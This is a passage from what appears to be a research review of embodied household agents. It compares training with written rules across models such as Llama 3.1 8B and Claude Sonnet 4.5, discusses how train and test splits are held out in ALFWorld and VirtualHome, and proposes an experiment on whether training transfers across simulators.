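|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written rules and notes | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training (BPO) | 89.6% |
| RoboAgent, 3 billion parameters | Training | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written rules and notes | 98.5% |

Training improved the small Llama model much more than written rules did. Claude, a much stronger model, beat every trained model in the table with the rules alone. A developer who can use a strong model would therefore do better to try a page of rules first. Training makes more sense for a small model that has to run on the robot itself.

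Written rules are also easier to change when the robot moves to a new environment. GPT-4o scored about the same in EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat without training, and BrainMem's written notes improved its scores in both. Trained systems such as RoboAgent or ADAPT's image judge would need new training exercises, while a person can rewrite a rule about the faucet in a minute.

Transfer is hard to judge partly because "unseen" can mean many things. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes ALFWorld as having 3,553 training tasks across six types of chore, with some of its 120 rooms held back for testing. An agent can do well in the held-back rooms by repeating a procedure it has practised many times.

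*World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (2025) uses a stricter design that tests new chores separately from new homes. In VirtualHome, it trains on 16 tasks in 6 homes and holds back 62 tasks and 14 homes. In ALFWorld, it holds back two of the six types of chore and one of the four types of room. The held-out chores, homes and rooms still come from the same simulator as the training data.

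None of these studies tested whether training teaches facts about homes that hold beyond one simulator. Such a test would have to change the simulator without making the model work out new commands. Researchers could train a model in one simulator, then give it the full list of commands and rules for another. They would compare it with two untrained copies, one given the same list and the other given the list plus a sentence such as "the sink's water comes from the faucet". If the trained model turned on the faucet more often than the copy given only the list, it would have learned something about sinks that applies beyond one simulator.
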